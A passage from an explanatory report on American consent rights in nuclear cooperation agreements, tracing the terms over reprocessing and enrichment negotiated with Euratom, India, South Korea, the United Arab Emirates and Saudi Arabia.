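The 1978 Act required the president to renegotiate older agreements to include the new consent rights. Congress could not rewrite Euratom's obligations by itself, but it could threaten to stop exports. It also gave Euratom a way to avoid a cutoff. Section 126 of the Atomic Energy Act let exports continue for two years to a group of nations that agreed to negotiate. The president could then extend this period one year at a time, on the same grounds that let him exempt a new agreement from the nine criteria.

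Euratom thus had to agree to talk but did not have to concede anything. Successive presidents granted the waiver every year, and formal negotiations on a new agreement did not open until March 1992.

The long-term consent that Washington offered in 1982 was much less useful to Euratom than to Japan. Standing consent removed an obstacle for Japan, which already had to ask permission. Euratom did not have to ask, and accepting consent on any terms meant admitting that the United States had a right to give it. GAO reports that member states saw the Act's requirements as intruding on their sovereign decisions about fuel cycles, and that delays in American case-by-case approvals had apparently made them even warier.

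### The agreement runs out

The 1960 agreement was due to expire on 31 December 1995, and that deadline did more to change Euratom's position than the 1978 Act had. A yearly waiver could allow exports under an agreement that lacked the terms the Act required. But without an agreement, American law would prohibit exports of reactor fuel to Euratom, and Japan could no longer send American-obligated fuel there for reprocessing.

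The European Commission's *Commission Communication to the Council Concerning the Conclusion of an Agreement* (1995) describes fifteen formal negotiating sessions. The two sides made good progress on research, safety and trade, but the consent rights delayed them. Early in 1994 the Commission told Secretary of State Warren Christopher that the best solution was to waive the Act's requirements. He refused in June but promised flexibility. The Commission then tried to improve the American offer of advance consent until it gave European industry as much predictability as a waiver would have.

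The United States had wanted its conditions to spread to material from other suppliers through ordinary industrial operations, such as use in a power reactor, which worried European companies. It finally gave way on this too, conceding that nothing would change in practice. The two sides signed the new agreement in Brussels on 7 November 1995.

### What Euratom had to ask for

The table compares the old position, as GAO describes it, with the terms of the *Agreement for Cooperation in the Peaceful Uses of Nuclear Energy* between Euratom and the United States.

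| Activity with American-obligated material | Before 1996 | Under the 1995 agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Reprocessing in the Community | No consent needed | Advance consent for listed plants |
| Making plutonium fuel | No consent needed | Advance consent for listed plants |
| Enrichment up to 20 per cent | No consent needed | Allowed |
| Enrichment above 20 per cent | No consent needed | Only on conditions agreed in writing |
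| Storing separated plutonium | No consent needed | Allowed at any listed site with standard physical protection |
| Sending low-enriched uranium outside the Community | Case-by-case consent | Advance consent for countries on an American list |
| Sending used fuel or plutonium outside the Community | Case-by-case consent | Still by request, except for plutonium going to Japan |

The agreement listed four reprocessing sites: La Hague and Marcoule in France, and Sellafield and Dounreay in Britain. Together they could handle about 4,700 tonnes of fuel a year, more than 20 times as much as Tokai. Euratom can add a plant by sending a notice with details of its safeguards and physical protection. The United States must acknowledge the notice within 30 days, and may say only that the notice has arrived. The United States can raise concerns in consultations, but it can't refuse the addition.

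Every consent is reciprocal, so the United States also has Euratom's permission to reprocess European material, but the American list of reprocessing plants reads "None". Some other reciprocal clauses had more practical effect. For example, neither side may use material supplied by the other for any military purpose, and Garvey (2012), in *Peaceful Use Restrictions on Uranium Enriched at the Urenco Uranium Enrichment Facility*, considered whether this limits which fuel can go into American reactors that make tritium for warheads.

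### Taking consent back

The United States can suspend its consent to reprocessing and plutonium fuel production, and Euratom can do the same to the United States. As in the Japanese agreement, this is for the most extreme circumstances. Several other conditions apply:

- There must be objective evidence of a serious security threat or a significant rise in proliferation risk. It must come from a situation as grave as those on an agreed list, which includes a nuclear explosion by a member without nuclear weapons, a member's withdrawal from the NPT, and a war that endangers the protection of the plants.
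- The two sides must first consult at the level of the US Cabinet and the European Commission. Only the president can then decide for the United States, and only the Council of the European Union for Euratom.
- A suspension covers the other side's reprocessing and plutonium fuel production as a whole. Washington cannot single out one plant that troubles it.
- Neither side may suspend consent over a disagreement about fuel-cycle choices, or to gain a commercial advantage.
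- During a suspension, Euratom may treat a quantity of material equal to its stock under the earlier agreements as subject only to their terms. For most of that stock the earlier terms required no consent to reprocess, so the plants could keep working on it.

If the United States suspended its consent on lesser grounds, Euratom could stop cooperating or terminate the agreement. The Commission told the Council that the consent was therefore "de facto" irrevocable. The Commission had an interest in making the deal look good, but GAO, which had no such interest, also found it "difficult to envision" a situation serious enough for a suspension.

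President Clinton described the power more broadly, telling Congress that the United States could suspend its approval if reprocessing ceased to meet the criteria in American law (U.S. House of Representatives, *Proposed Agreement for Cooperation in the Peaceful Uses of Nuclear Energy*, 1995). The text of the agreement doesn't support this, because a plant could fall short of an American criterion without creating anything like the emergencies on the list. The Commission had also feared that Congress might change the criteria, but believed it had protected Euratom against this. If a new American law blocked the trade the agreement provides for, Euratom could treat that as a violation and end its cooperation.

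### What each side claimed, and the objections in Congress

The Commission counted several gains besides the near-permanent consent. Exports of low-enriched uranium to approved countries no longer each needed an American decision. The United States agreed to end its older agreements with Austria, Finland, Portugal, Spain and Sweden, which had left those members on less favourable terms. It also gave what the Commission called the most extensive American guarantees ever against interference in a trading partner's nuclear industry.

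Clinton told Congress that the agreement would "substantially upgrade" American controls. On paper it did, by adding a consent right over reprocessing and a power of suspension, both of which the earlier agreements lacked. In practice, the article that subjects European reprocessing to American consent also gives that consent, by providing that the listed activities "may be carried out". The main veto that Washington could still use case by case was over used fuel and plutonium leaving the Community, and it had held that veto since the early agreements.

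Three members of Congress, Edward Markey, Richard Lugar and William Roth, asked GAO whether these terms met the requirements of Section 123. In 1988 GAO had found that Japan's 30-year consent did not meet them. This time it concluded that the agreement met the Act's requirements on retransfer, reprocessing and storage. It also noted that Congress had not restricted advance consents in the eight years since the Japanese agreement.

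That silence is evidence that Congress had accepted the practice, but it does not resolve GAO's earlier doubt that anyone could judge proliferation risk 30 years ahead. The Euratom case was easier to judge. Officials said they knew enough about the listed plants, and all four reprocessing sites were in countries that already had nuclear weapons, whereas the timely warning test concerns diversion by countries without them. The doubt still applied to any reprocessing plant that Euratom might later add in another member state.

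Senator Glenn asked GAO about tracking and physical security. GAO's *EURATOM* (1996) found that the Energy Department's system had a very limited ability to track American material abroad, and that its planned replacement would probably fail. The new agreement would not fix this, because under an arrangement then in negotiation, Euratom would report its total stock of American-origin material once a year without saying which country or plant held it. The United States would know how much plutonium was subject to its conditions, but could not tell from the report whether it was at La Hague or at a fuel factory in Belgium.

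Clinton's case was mainly that Euratom's members were safe partners. They all belonged to the NPT, were close allies or friends of the United States, and had traded nuclear goods with it for decades without any proliferation risk. Euratom also ran its own strict inspections. Clinton said the agreement met every legal requirement, needed no exemption, and would show that the United States was a reliable supplier. He did not address the tracking problem in his message.

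Congress did not block the agreement, but its review ran past the end of 1995. No agreement was in force from 1 January 1996 until the new one took effect on 12 April. Shipments of American nuclear material to Euratom stopped, and Japan had to stop sending American-origin material there.

### Why Euratom could wait

Euratom did not need much from the United States. It had the largest reprocessing plants on the list, and it could buy enrichment in France or from Urenco, a British, Dutch and German company. It could also buy uranium elsewhere, although other sellers set conditions too. Canada had halted deliveries to Europe in 1977 to get stricter conditions. The Commission said the Union was "no longer dependent on the U.S. in the nuclear sector".

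American sales figures support this. GAO found that from 1989 to 1993 the Energy Department billed Euratom customers about $168 million for enrichment and Japanese customers about $1.6 billion, nearly ten times as much.

The United States Enrichment Corporation, then owned by the government, expected to lose European contracts worth about $160 million if the US-Euratom agreement lapsed, and it thought another $470 million was in jeopardy. It also considered $1.8 billion of possible new business with Euratom and Japan at risk. American industry representatives expected both to turn to other suppliers. The United States would therefore have lost sales from a cut-off without stopping European reprocessing.

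Euratom was more exposed as a seller. Its plants reprocessed fuel for customers in Japan and Switzerland, and much of it was subject to American conditions. From 1980 to 1994 Japan sent Euratom about 4,500 tonnes of American-origin enriched uranium, mostly in used fuel, and about 37 tonnes of plutonium. Washington could block further shipments through its rights over Japan, whatever Euratom's own obligations. The Commission estimated that a lapse of many years could put up to 10 billion ECU (the European currency unit of the time) of European business at risk. It was less worried about a short gap, because most of the foreign fuel was already in the Union.

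The European Union held an average of 341 tonnes of plutonium in 1994, of which about 31 per cent, or 106 tonnes, was American-obligated. The United States wanted wide, indefinite consent rights over the existing stock, and the Commission refused. The United States had already delivered the fuel that this plutonium came from, so it had little left to withhold.

Japan and Euratom faced the same American law and the same presidents, and both relied on the United States for their defence. Japan bought far more American enrichment than Euratom and had to ask permission for each shipment, while Euratom went 17 years after the 1978 Act without conceding a right over reprocessing. This suggests that control of supply matters more than military protection. The comparison is imperfect, because Euratom was a bloc with two nuclear-armed members, which gave it more political weight than Japan. It also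 started from a better agreement, and the yearly waivers preserved those terms.

### The end of the first term

The agreement's initial 30-year term ended on 12 April 2026. It renews automatically for five years at a time unless one side gives written notice six months before a term ends, so notice to end it in 2026 was due by about 12 October 2025. Kerr and Nikitin still listed the Euratom agreement in September 2026, with the original expiry date and the five-year renewal rule. This is consistent with an automatic extension to 12 April 2031, although they do not separately record the extension.

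Even a notice of termination would not have ended the agreement at once. Safeguards, the peaceful-use obligation and the American right over retransfers survive termination. The two sides must try to agree on which other rights also survive. If they cannot, material equal to the pre-1996 stock returns to the old terms and an arbitral tribunal decides about the rest. The whole agreement stays in force until they agree or the tribunal rules. If the tribunal ended the remaining rights over some material, either side could demand that material back but would have to pay for it.

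The Community began the second term with 27 members, more than when it signed, but it had lost two of the four original reprocessing sites. Those two, Sellafield and Dounreay, are in Britain, which left Euratom and has had its own agreement with the United States since 31 December 2020.

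## India: consent granted for a plant not yet built

India has never joined the NPT, whereas Japan and all the Euratom states belonged to it when the United States gave them advance consent to reprocess. India exploded a nuclear device in 1974 and tested weapons in 1998, and after 1980 American law kept it from buying American reactor fuel. In 2008 it still obtained consent to reprocess American-obligated fuel, but only in a plant it had not yet built. The two governments had by then already had a long dispute over reprocessing used fuel from Tarapur, a power station near Bombay.

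### Tarapur

American companies built the Tarapur reactors under a cooperation agreement of August 1963. According to the Congressional Research Service's 2012 report *U.S. Nuclear Cooperation with India*, this agreement was unusual because it guaranteed fuel for the reactors. In return, India could use anything supplied for the station only for peaceful purposes. From 1971 the IAEA applied safeguards there at both governments' request.

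India called its 1974 explosion peaceful, but Congress responded with the 1978 Act, which required countries to accept IAEA safeguards on all their nuclear facilities as a condition of supply. India would not accept inspections of the plants it had built itself. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) refused to license more fuel for Tarapur, but President Carter overrode it by executive order and allowed two more shipments. The House voted to block them, but a similar resolution failed in the Senate, 46 to 48.

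Carter's officials argued that the new safeguards rule did not cover these shipments because of the dates of the applications and the due date of the first delivery. An NRC paper of 1980 called this a "conclusory assertion" and noted that it seemed to reverse earlier official positions. Joseph Nye, who had worked on the Tokai question, had told Congress soon after the Act passed that a recipient would need full safeguards within two years. The exports stopped after 1980.

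Tarapur stayed open after the cut-off because France took over the fuel supply under the terms of the American agreement. *Oral Answers to Questions* (1982), from India's upper house, the Rajya Sabha, records that members were asking ministers about the French arrangement by October of that year. France kept supplying fuel until it adopted its own full-safeguards rule in 1995. China also supplied the station in the 1990s, and Russia did so from 2001 to 2004.

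That left the used fuel, from which India wanted to extract plutonium. A 1993 press report, reposted by Sikh Heritage Education, quotes both sides shortly before the agreement expired that October. India's Atomic Energy Commission held that the fuel was Indian property and that expiry would free it from safeguards and allow India to reprocess it. An American official replied that reprocessing required US consent even after expiry, and that US law made consent unlikely. Business India (1993) argued that India could have reprocessed the fuel as early as 1983 because the United States had not completed the supply contract.

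The Wisconsin Project's *Tarapur*, a brief for the American side from about 1984, argued that the United States could forbid the extraction. India was also claiming that from 1993 it could use the plutonium for any purpose, including weapons. The brief said this claim itself breached the agreement, and that Washington could get France to withhold fuel until India withdrew the claim.

According to the Indian commission, the 1963 agreement allowed reprocessing after a "joint determination" by the two governments. Japan's 1968 agreement used the same phrase, where it covered only whether safeguards would work at the plant. If it meant the same for India, the United States had a say over safeguards but no general right to refuse reprocessing. The Indian claim about weapons was much weaker, since a promise of peaceful use would mean little if the recipient could wait for the agreement to expire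 and then use the material as it liked. Neither side gave way, and India kept the fuel in storage.

### The bargain of 2005 to 2008

In July 2005 President George W. Bush promised Prime Minister Manmohan Singh that he would seek "full civil nuclear energy cooperation" with India. Bush wanted a closer partnership with India generally. Under Secretary of State Nicholas Burns told senators that the partnership included civil nuclear trade because India had made that trade the central issue.

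India agreed to separate its civilian nuclear facilities from its military ones and place the civilian ones under IAEA safeguards. Under its separation plan, 14 of its 22 power reactors would come under safeguards by 2014. The plan left out the other eight power reactors, as well as the breeder reactors, the enrichment plants and most of the reprocessing plants.

American law still stood in the way, because India had weapons but did not count as a nuclear-weapon state under the NPT. In December 2006 Congress passed the Hyde Act, which let the president exempt an agreement with India from:

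- the requirement of IAEA safeguards on all peaceful nuclear activities;
- congressional review of export licences under the full-safeguards rule;
- the export cut-off that would otherwise follow from India's 1998 tests and its continuing weapons work.

The Act kept the American right to approve reprocessing and the export cut-off for any future test. It also set seven conditions, including a credible separation plan, an IAEA safeguards agreement and a change in the rules of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, a body of exporting states that the United States had created in response to the 1974 test.

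Imported uranium could also help India's weapons programme by freeing domestic uranium for military use. Congress addressed this only as a matter of policy, writing in the U.S. Code that the United States should "encourage India not to increase its production of fissile material" at facilities without safeguards. India made no binding promise on that point.

In September 2008, after a campaign by Washington, the suppliers' group exempted India from the full safeguards it had required since 1992. Several members wanted the exemption to end automatically if India held another nuclear test, and some wanted a ban on selling it enrichment and reprocessing technology. The final text included neither provision. It noted that India would continue its voluntary moratorium on testing, and allowed members to consult if circumstances changed. In 2011 the group made NPT membership a condition for buying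 enrichment and reprocessing technology, which excluded India. Each supplier could still decide for itself whether to sell India reactors and fuel.

Singh's government depended on the votes of left-wing parties outside its coalition. They withdrew their support over the deal in July 2008, and the government narrowly survived a confidence vote two weeks later. The US Congress approved the deal by 298 votes to 117 in the House and 86 to 13 in the Senate. The agreement entered into force on 6 December 2008 and runs for 40 years.

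### Consent with a condition

Indian negotiators insisted on reprocessing because it was central to their plans for nuclear power, according to World Nuclear News' *123 Agreement could see IAEA-controlled reprocessing* (2007). They had seen at Tarapur what could happen to used fuel without a clear right to reprocess it. They also cared about status, so the agreement describes India as a state with advanced nuclear technology and promises it the "same benefits and advantages" as other such states.

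The United States at first resisted giving India long-term advance consent. The Carnegie Endowment's *Moving Forward on the US India Nuclear Deal* (2010) explains that a 1982 presidential memorandum limited such consent to Japan and the European Union. Extending it to India meant giving a country outside the NPT terms that most NPT members could not get.

The compromise is in Article 6 of the agreement, reproduced in the U.S. Department of State's *U.S and India Release Text of 123 Agreement* (2007). The two governments "grant each other consent to reprocess" material supplied under the agreement and material that has been through supplied reactors. Before that consent takes effect, India must "establish a new national reprocessing facility" that handles only safeguarded material, and the two governments must agree on procedures for running it. Any plutonium the plant separates may go only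 to Indian facilities under IAEA safeguards.

India thus got consent in principle in 2008, but the United States delayed its use. The agreement protected India from an endless negotiation by requiring talks on the procedures to begin within six months of a request and finish within a year. Although the consent is reciprocal, only India had to build and pay for a plant, and the agreement set no deadline for finishing it.

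Article 6, which contains both the consent requirement and the standing consent, is also among the provisions that survive if the agreement ends. In this respect the Indian text is better for the recipient than the Japanese one, under which the consent requirement would outlast the agreement but the standing consent would not.

The new consent does not seem to settle the older dispute over the Tarapur fuel. It covers material transferred under the 2008 agreement or produced with equipment transferred under it, but the Tarapur fuel arrived under the 1963 agreement.

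### The arrangement of July 2010

On 3 February 2009, India asked for talks on the procedures. The negotiators disagreed about how many plants to cover, how to protect them physically, and when the United States could suspend its consent. They finished on 29 March 2010. India reportedly refused to sign contracts with American reactor companies until the matter was settled.

According to The Hindu, the United States wanted one plant and a broad right to suspend, while India wanted several plants and narrow grounds for suspension. They settled on two plants, which India may expand or modify. Indian officials told the newspaper that India could therefore add capacity without negotiating again. That is true of extensions to the two plants, but Kerr and Nikitin note that any additional plant would need a new subsequent arrangement, which would have to go to Congress.

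Congress had given itself 30 days of continuous session to review this arrangement, instead of the usual 15. Energy Secretary Steven Chu submitted it on 11 May 2010 with an assessment that it would not increase the risk of proliferation. Congress did not object, and the two governments signed it on 30 July.

Once India has built a plant, it must notify the United States and confirm that it has agreed on safeguards with the IAEA. Under the U.S.-Indian *Arrangements and Procedures*, the United States must reply within 30 days and may only confirm that it received the notice. The Euratom agreement treats new plants the same way. The United States therefore has no second chance to refuse, even though it consented before anyone could inspect the plants. To make up for this, the Indian arrangement sets out what the IAEA must be able to do there, such as review the design, install its own instruments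 and check the inventory after a yearly clean-out.

American officials will see much less than the IAEA's inspectors. They may visit within six months of a plant's opening and once every five years after that, or more often if both sides agree. A team of up to ten people may look at the perimeter, its access points and the central alarm station, and discuss security with the staff. It may not bring equipment, and India may keep it out of sensitive areas. A visit could reveal a weak fence or a badly run alarm station, but the Americans would have to rely on the IAEA to learn whether any plutonium was missing.

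NTI, an American non-proliferation group, points out that safeguards will cover the reprocessing plants but not India's breeder reactor, which also makes plutonium. India could not lawfully use plutonium from American-obligated fuel in that reactor, because the 2008 agreement confines such plutonium to safeguarded facilities.

### How the United States could suspend its consent

Either government may suspend reprocessing in exceptional circumstances, though in practice only the United States would have a reason to. It would have to follow these steps:

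1. Consult India, giving special consideration to the uninterrupted running of Indian reactors and to possible losses to the Indian economy.
2. Decide, at the highest level of government, that suspension is unavoidable because of a serious threat to American national security or to the physical protection of the plant or its material.
3. Give India its reasons in writing.
4. Confine the suspension to the plant in question and to three months, unless it gives specific written reasons for an extension.
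5. Review the case with India at the highest level within those three months.
6. If the suspension lasts more than six months, discuss compensation for lost electricity and broken contracts.

Only American-obligated material would be affected, so the plant could keep reprocessing other material. The United States may not use the security ground to pursue a disagreement about fuel-cycle choices, gain a commercial advantage or hinder India's peaceful programme. It also may not use that ground to object to India's nuclear activities outside safeguards, which include the weapons programme.

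Indian commentators differed over how much this protected India. Varadarajan (2010), in *U.S. can suspend reprocessing if ‘national security’ is threatened*, pointed to the detailed consultations and the excluded grounds. *Full official text and key features of U.S.-India reprocessing agreement* (2010), a critical commentary, called the American right "unfettered" and the assurances around it political.

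The critic has the stronger legal argument. Each government judges for itself whether a threat exists and whether suspension is unavoidable. India could ask for negotiations but could not take the question to a tribunal. The United States can extend a suspension for as long as it keeps giving reasons, and after six months it must discuss compensation but need not pay any. Still, a president who suspended on a thin pretext would have to defend the decision repeatedly to another head of government and would put the rest of the nuclear trade at risk. These deterrents depend on the United States having some trade with India to lose.

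### If India tests again

The 2008 agreement does not mention nuclear testing, so each government could defend it at home with its own account of what would happen after a test.

Under American law, the Section 129 export cut-off would apply to a new Indian nuclear test unless the president waived it. Nothing in the agreement would prevent the cut-off. Either side may terminate the agreement on a year's notice, and may stop cooperating during that year if consultations fail. The United States could also demand its material and equipment back if it gave notice before the agreement ended and paid compensation.

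India did win a provision requiring the two sides to consider, before ending cooperation, whether the cause was a "serious concern about a changed security environment" or a response to similar actions by other states. If Pakistan or China tested a nuclear weapon first, India could argue that its own test was justified and that trade should continue. The Congressional Research Service concludes that the United States would have to consider this argument but could still end cooperation.

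They disagreed more seriously about fuel. The agreement commits the United States to support an Indian "strategic reserve of nuclear fuel" to guard against supply disruptions over the lifetime of India's reactors. If supplies still failed, the two governments would convene a group of friendly suppliers, including Russia, France and the United Kingdom, to restore them. In February 2008 an Indian official claimed that India had the right to stockpile enough fuel for the reactors' whole lives. A spokesperson for the governing Congress party later indicated that the reserve would keep the reactors running if other countries stopped supplying India after a nuclear test.

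The Bush administration rejected that reading. It told Congress that the fuel assurances were political commitments, not legally binding ones, and applied only to disruptions that were not India's fault. Congress wrote into law that a fuel reserve should match "reasonable reactor operating requirements". The law also made it American policy to stop other suppliers from filling the gap if American exports ended.

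The Americans are right on the legal point, because promising to support a fuel reserve does not commit them to keep selling fuel after a nuclear test. The practical result would depend on other suppliers. American law can stop only American exports, on the day the president finds that India has tested. New Zealand declared in 2008 that a test would void the suppliers' group exemption, but the group can cut off supply only by consensus. Russia agreed in 2009 to continue supplying fuel even if its own agreement with India ended.

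A nuclear test might not give the United States grounds to suspend reprocessing under the 2010 arrangement. India could argue that the test was one of the military activities that the security ground for suspension excludes. Washington would then have to end cooperation altogether or show that the test had created some other serious threat to its security.

### Reactors, liability and the missing plant

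India had built neither of the two reprocessing plants by June 2012. Kerr and Nikitin described the arrangement again in September 2026 without mentioning a completed plant. This is only weak evidence that the plants were still unfinished, because they were explaining the legal procedure and did not discuss construction. India's dealings with the United States gave it little reason to hurry, because American reactors had not arrived either.

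The only American-supplied power reactors in India are the old ones at Tarapur. In 2008 India said it intended to buy at least 10,000 megawatts of American reactors, and in 2009 it set aside sites for them. Westinghouse hoped to build its AP1000 reactors at Kovvada, in Andhra Pradesh. But Westinghouse's talks with the state nuclear company had been stalled for years, according to NDTV's May 2026 report *Rules Eased, US Eyes India's New $300-Billion Nuclear Goldmine*.

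The main obstacle was a 2010 Indian law that could make a reactor's supplier, as well as its operator, liable for an accident. In The Tribune's *SHANTI Act has opened door for new day*, Maria Korsnick, head of the American nuclear industry's trade association, blamed unresolved liability for a lack of significant progress over 20 years. The consent right does not appear to have been the problem, since India had settled the reprocessing terms in 2010, before its negotiators had any contract to sign.

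In December 2025 India's parliament passed the SHANTI Act, which replaced the 2010 law and eased suppliers' liability. It also let private companies build, own and operate nuclear power stations for the first time. A Westinghouse executive called the new liability terms "good enough" and thought contracts could cover the remaining gaps.

In August 2026, the government published draft rules requiring operators to hold insurance or other financial security (Jacob, 2026, *SHANTI Act draft rules set operator liability, financial safeguards*). American companies were preparing detailed comments later that month, according to *US nuclear industry set to make detailed submissions to India* (The New Indian Express, 2026).

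Sahdev and Das (2026) point out in *India opened the reactor, not the fuel* that the Act reserves enrichment and reprocessing for the state. So even if a private company bought an American reactor, the Indian government would still be responsible for reprocessing the reactor's used fuel and for keeping to the American terms.

Private ownership complicates American control of technology. A company needs authorisation from the Energy Department, under rules known as Part 810, to share reactor designs or operating know-how abroad. It can get this without a Section 123 agreement, so designs can reach India long before a reactor does. The Hyde Act requires the United States to track such technology, including when it passes from one Indian organisation to another. By 2012 India had given retransfer assurances for several state-owned bodies but not for private ones, and the SHANTI Act increases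 the number of private companies that might need them.

### What an unused right is worth

For now, the American consent right gives Washington very little control over Indian reprocessing. Without reactor sales, the 2008 agreement has probably produced little or no American-obligated material. India can reprocess fuel from its own reactors without asking, and Russia granted it consent in advance for Russian fuel. The United States promised in 2010 to press other suppliers to set terms like its own, but it cannot force them to.

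The United States had the most leverage over India before September 2008, while India still needed the suppliers' group to change its rules and the United States was leading the campaign for that change. During that period, India agreed to open 14 reactors to inspection and to build a separate plant for safeguarded fuel. Once the group granted the exemption, India could buy from France, Russia and Kazakhstan, and the United States could not revoke the exemption alone.

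The consent right would matter more if Westinghouse built reactors at Kovvada, because it would cover all the plutonium made in them, whoever sold the fuel. After some years, India would have a growing stock of used fuel that it could reprocess only at a plant built on the agreed terms, and it would need American parts and services to keep the reactors running.

Tarapur suggests that a consent right can delay reprocessing even when the recipient disputes it. Some in India believed that from 1983 their country was free to reprocess the fuel, yet it was still in storage ten years later. This was probably partly because India stood to lose French deliveries under the American agreement. But India had plutonium from other reactors, and the American veto over Tarapur's fuel did not stop it from testing weapons in 1998.

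## South Korea and the Gulf states: one supplier, different terms

South Korea, the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia have all negotiated with the United States over enrichment and reprocessing. Unlike India, all three belong to the NPT and rely on American military support, but their terms are very different. South Korea may enrich American-obligated uranium if Washington agrees, while the Emirates promised not to enrich at all. Saudi Arabia signed an agreement in July 2026 that could lead to an American enrichment plant on Saudi soil.

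### South Korea's French plant

In the early 1970s President Park Chung-hee's government began secret work towards a nuclear weapon after the United States withdrew one of its two army divisions from South Korea. In 1975 the government agreed to buy a small reprocessing plant from a French company. To stop the sale, the Ford administration made financing for South Korea's second power reactor depend on whether Seoul cancelled the plant, and warned that going ahead would endanger the whole relationship, including military protection. Canada, which was selling South Korea a reactor of its own, also objected. Seoul cancelled the plant in January 1976.

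The United States stopped South Korea from buying a French reprocessing plant by using a loan, a reactor and the alliance as leverage, rather than a consent right. It could object to reprocessing fuel from American-supplied reactors, but it had no right to forbid South Korea to buy the plant or to reprocess other suppliers' fuel there. Control of supply can't explain the whole result, because the threat to military protection also mattered.

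Twenty months later, the United States let Japan start up its reprocessing plant at Tokai. Japan had already built the plant, and American officials did not suspect Japan of seeking a bomb. South Korean governments nonetheless kept asking for the same treatment. In 1992 North and South Korea each promised not to have enrichment or reprocessing plants. North Korea broke the promise, but South Korea still has neither kind of plant.

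### The 2015 agreement

South Korea's old agreement with the United States was due to expire in March 2014. The two governments extended it by two years because they couldn't agree on enrichment and reprocessing. South Korea wanted advance consent for both. Its storage pools for used fuel were filling up, and it wanted to sell reactors abroad with a secure supply of fuel. American officials worried about setting a precedent and about North Korea's reaction.

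Under the new agreement, signed in June 2015, South Korea may enrich US-obligated uranium to below 20 per cent uranium-235 if the two governments first consult in a high-level joint commission and then agree in writing. South Korea's vice foreign minister and the US deputy energy secretary lead the commission.

South Korea got part of what it wanted on used fuel. It received advance consent to send used fuel to Britain or France for reprocessing, but it must ask again before any plutonium comes back. It may also carry out, at listed laboratories, the early steps of pyroprocessing, an electrochemical way of treating used fuel, but it needs American approval for the later steps, which recover plutonium mixed with other elements.

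The enrichment clause added little in law, because under Section 123a any partner may enrich American-obligated uranium if the United States approves. Menton (2026), in *Is the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal Moving From the Gold Standard*, points out that agreements do not usually spell out this possibility. South Korea gained a named body to take a request to and an upper limit that both sides had already accepted. It had no assurance that the United States would ever approve enrichment, and the United States did not do so for ten years.

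### The October 2025 summit and the talks that followed

President Trump met President Lee Jae-myung in Gyeongju on 29 October 2025. In a joint fact sheet two weeks later, the United States said it supported a process leading to civil enrichment and reprocessing in South Korea, consistent with the 2015 agreement and subject to American law. The Arms Control Association (2026) says this reversed long-standing American opposition.

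American support for a process does not amount to consent, because the 2015 agreement still requires the United States and South Korea to agree in writing on enrichment. American approval of reprocessing would have to go through the subsequent arrangement procedure, with notice to Congress. In September 2026 the two governments were still negotiating the scope of an enrichment programme. The Arms Control Association says the programme will not include American technology, so South Korea would have to develop its own centrifuges or find another supplier.

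In the fact sheet, the United States also gave approval for South Korea to build nuclear-powered attack submarines. American-obligated uranium from a civil enrichment plant could not fuel them, because the peaceful-use obligation excludes military purposes. Kerr and Nikitin note that the Atomic Energy Act deals separately with exports of reactors for naval propulsion.

South Korea had more to bargain with in 2025 than in 1975. It had become an exporter of reactors, and in the same fact sheet it confirmed a promise to invest $350 billion in the United States, including $150 billion in shipbuilding. The two presidents settled the nuclear terms and the investment together, though the fact sheet does not present one as given in exchange for the other. The United States still protected South Korea militarily, but it was now willing to discuss what it had refused for decades.

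### The Emirati promise

The United Arab Emirates wanted power reactors but had no nuclear industry when it negotiated its agreement. To reassure other governments, it announced in 2008 that it would forgo enrichment and reprocessing at home. The 2009 agreement turned that policy into the binding ban described earlier, which became known as the "gold standard". Members of Congress often use the term to include the Additional Protocol as well, an agreement that gives IAEA inspectors wider access than ordinary safeguards do. According to Menton, only two of the 26 agreements in force, those with the Emirates and Taiwan, meet this standard.

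The Emirates gave up little at the time by accepting the ban because, as Menton also notes, most countries have found it cheaper to buy enriched uranium than to make it. The agreement took effect in December 2009, and within weeks the Emirates ordered four reactors from the South Korean company KEPCO. American companies had lost the sale, but the Emirates still needed the agreement with the United States because KEPCO had developed its design from an American one and used American components. This let the United States set conditions on the sale.

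In return for the ban, the United States promised the Emirates, in an agreed minute to the 2009 agreement, terms no less favourable than those it gives any other non-nuclear-weapon state in the Middle East. If one of those states gets better terms, the Emirates can ask for the details and then for talks on amending their own agreement to match.

The clause commits the United States only to consult about an amendment lifting the ban, and any amendment would have to go before Congress. South Korea's terms do not trigger the clause, because South Korea is outside the region. But a Saudi agreement that included a route to enrichment would give the Emirates good grounds to ask for the same.

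The Emirates cannot use this clause to stop the United States from making a deal with Saudi Arabia, so it is not a consent right. It does make such a deal less attractive to the United States, which may have to give the Emirates any concession it gives Saudi Arabia.

### What Saudi Arabia wanted

Saudi Arabia has no power reactors. In 2017 it approved a plan for two large ones, and it later asked four companies to bid: Rosatom of Russia, China National Nuclear Corporation, EDF of France and KEPCO. It also wanted to make its own fuel. In 2019 its energy minister said the kingdom wanted "to go for the full cycle", including enrichment, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Prospects for U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Energy Cooperation*.

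The economic case for Saudi enrichment is weak. The Arms Control Association cites a 2022 report by the IAEA and the Nuclear Energy Agency that found Saudi uranium deposits "severely uneconomic" to mine. A country without a reactor also has no immediate use for enriched uranium. Critics therefore pay more attention to Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman's 2018 statement that if Iran developed a bomb, Saudi Arabia would follow "as soon as possible".

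Saudi Arabia and the United States negotiated for more than a decade, but the talks stalled because Saudi Arabia would not accept the Additional Protocol or give up enrichment and reprocessing. As a senator, Marco Rubio wrote a bill with Senator Edward Markey that would have required both, but as secretary of state he defended an agreement without either condition.

### Two years of study

The two energy ministers signed the agreement in July 2026, and Trump sent it to Congress on 24 August. It would last 30 years. The public text allows enrichment of American-obligated uranium "if the parties agree in writing", but only after a Joint Enrichment and Conversion Study. The Arms Control Association, which reviewed the text, sets out the sequence:

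1. The study begins once the agreement is in force and takes two years. It looks at whether enrichment in the two countries would be commercially viable and which technologies could be used, taking account of inspection and proliferation risk.
2. The two governments then consult on whether to transfer sensitive technology and what domestic approvals this would need.
3. If they go ahead with a plant using American technology, it may enrich uranium up to 5 per cent.
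4. They may raise the limit to 20 per cent after another study devoted to that level.

The higher limit of 20 per cent matters because enriching uranium to that level takes most of the work needed to reach weapons grade, which is about 90 per cent enrichment. The limit is also well above the 3.67 per cent that Iran accepted in the 2015 nuclear deal.

According to an administration memo cited in NPR's *Trump administration signs commercial nuclear deal with Saudi Arabia* (2026), the agreement provides a legal pathway for transferring fuel-cycle technology but does not oblige the United States to transfer it. Energy Secretary Chris Wright said there was no reason to bring enrichment to the kingdom in the near term, since it didn't "even have a nuclear reactor yet". Trump said there would be no enrichment at all, which is hard to reconcile with an agreement that describes how to approve it.

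The table compares the main terms for the three countries.
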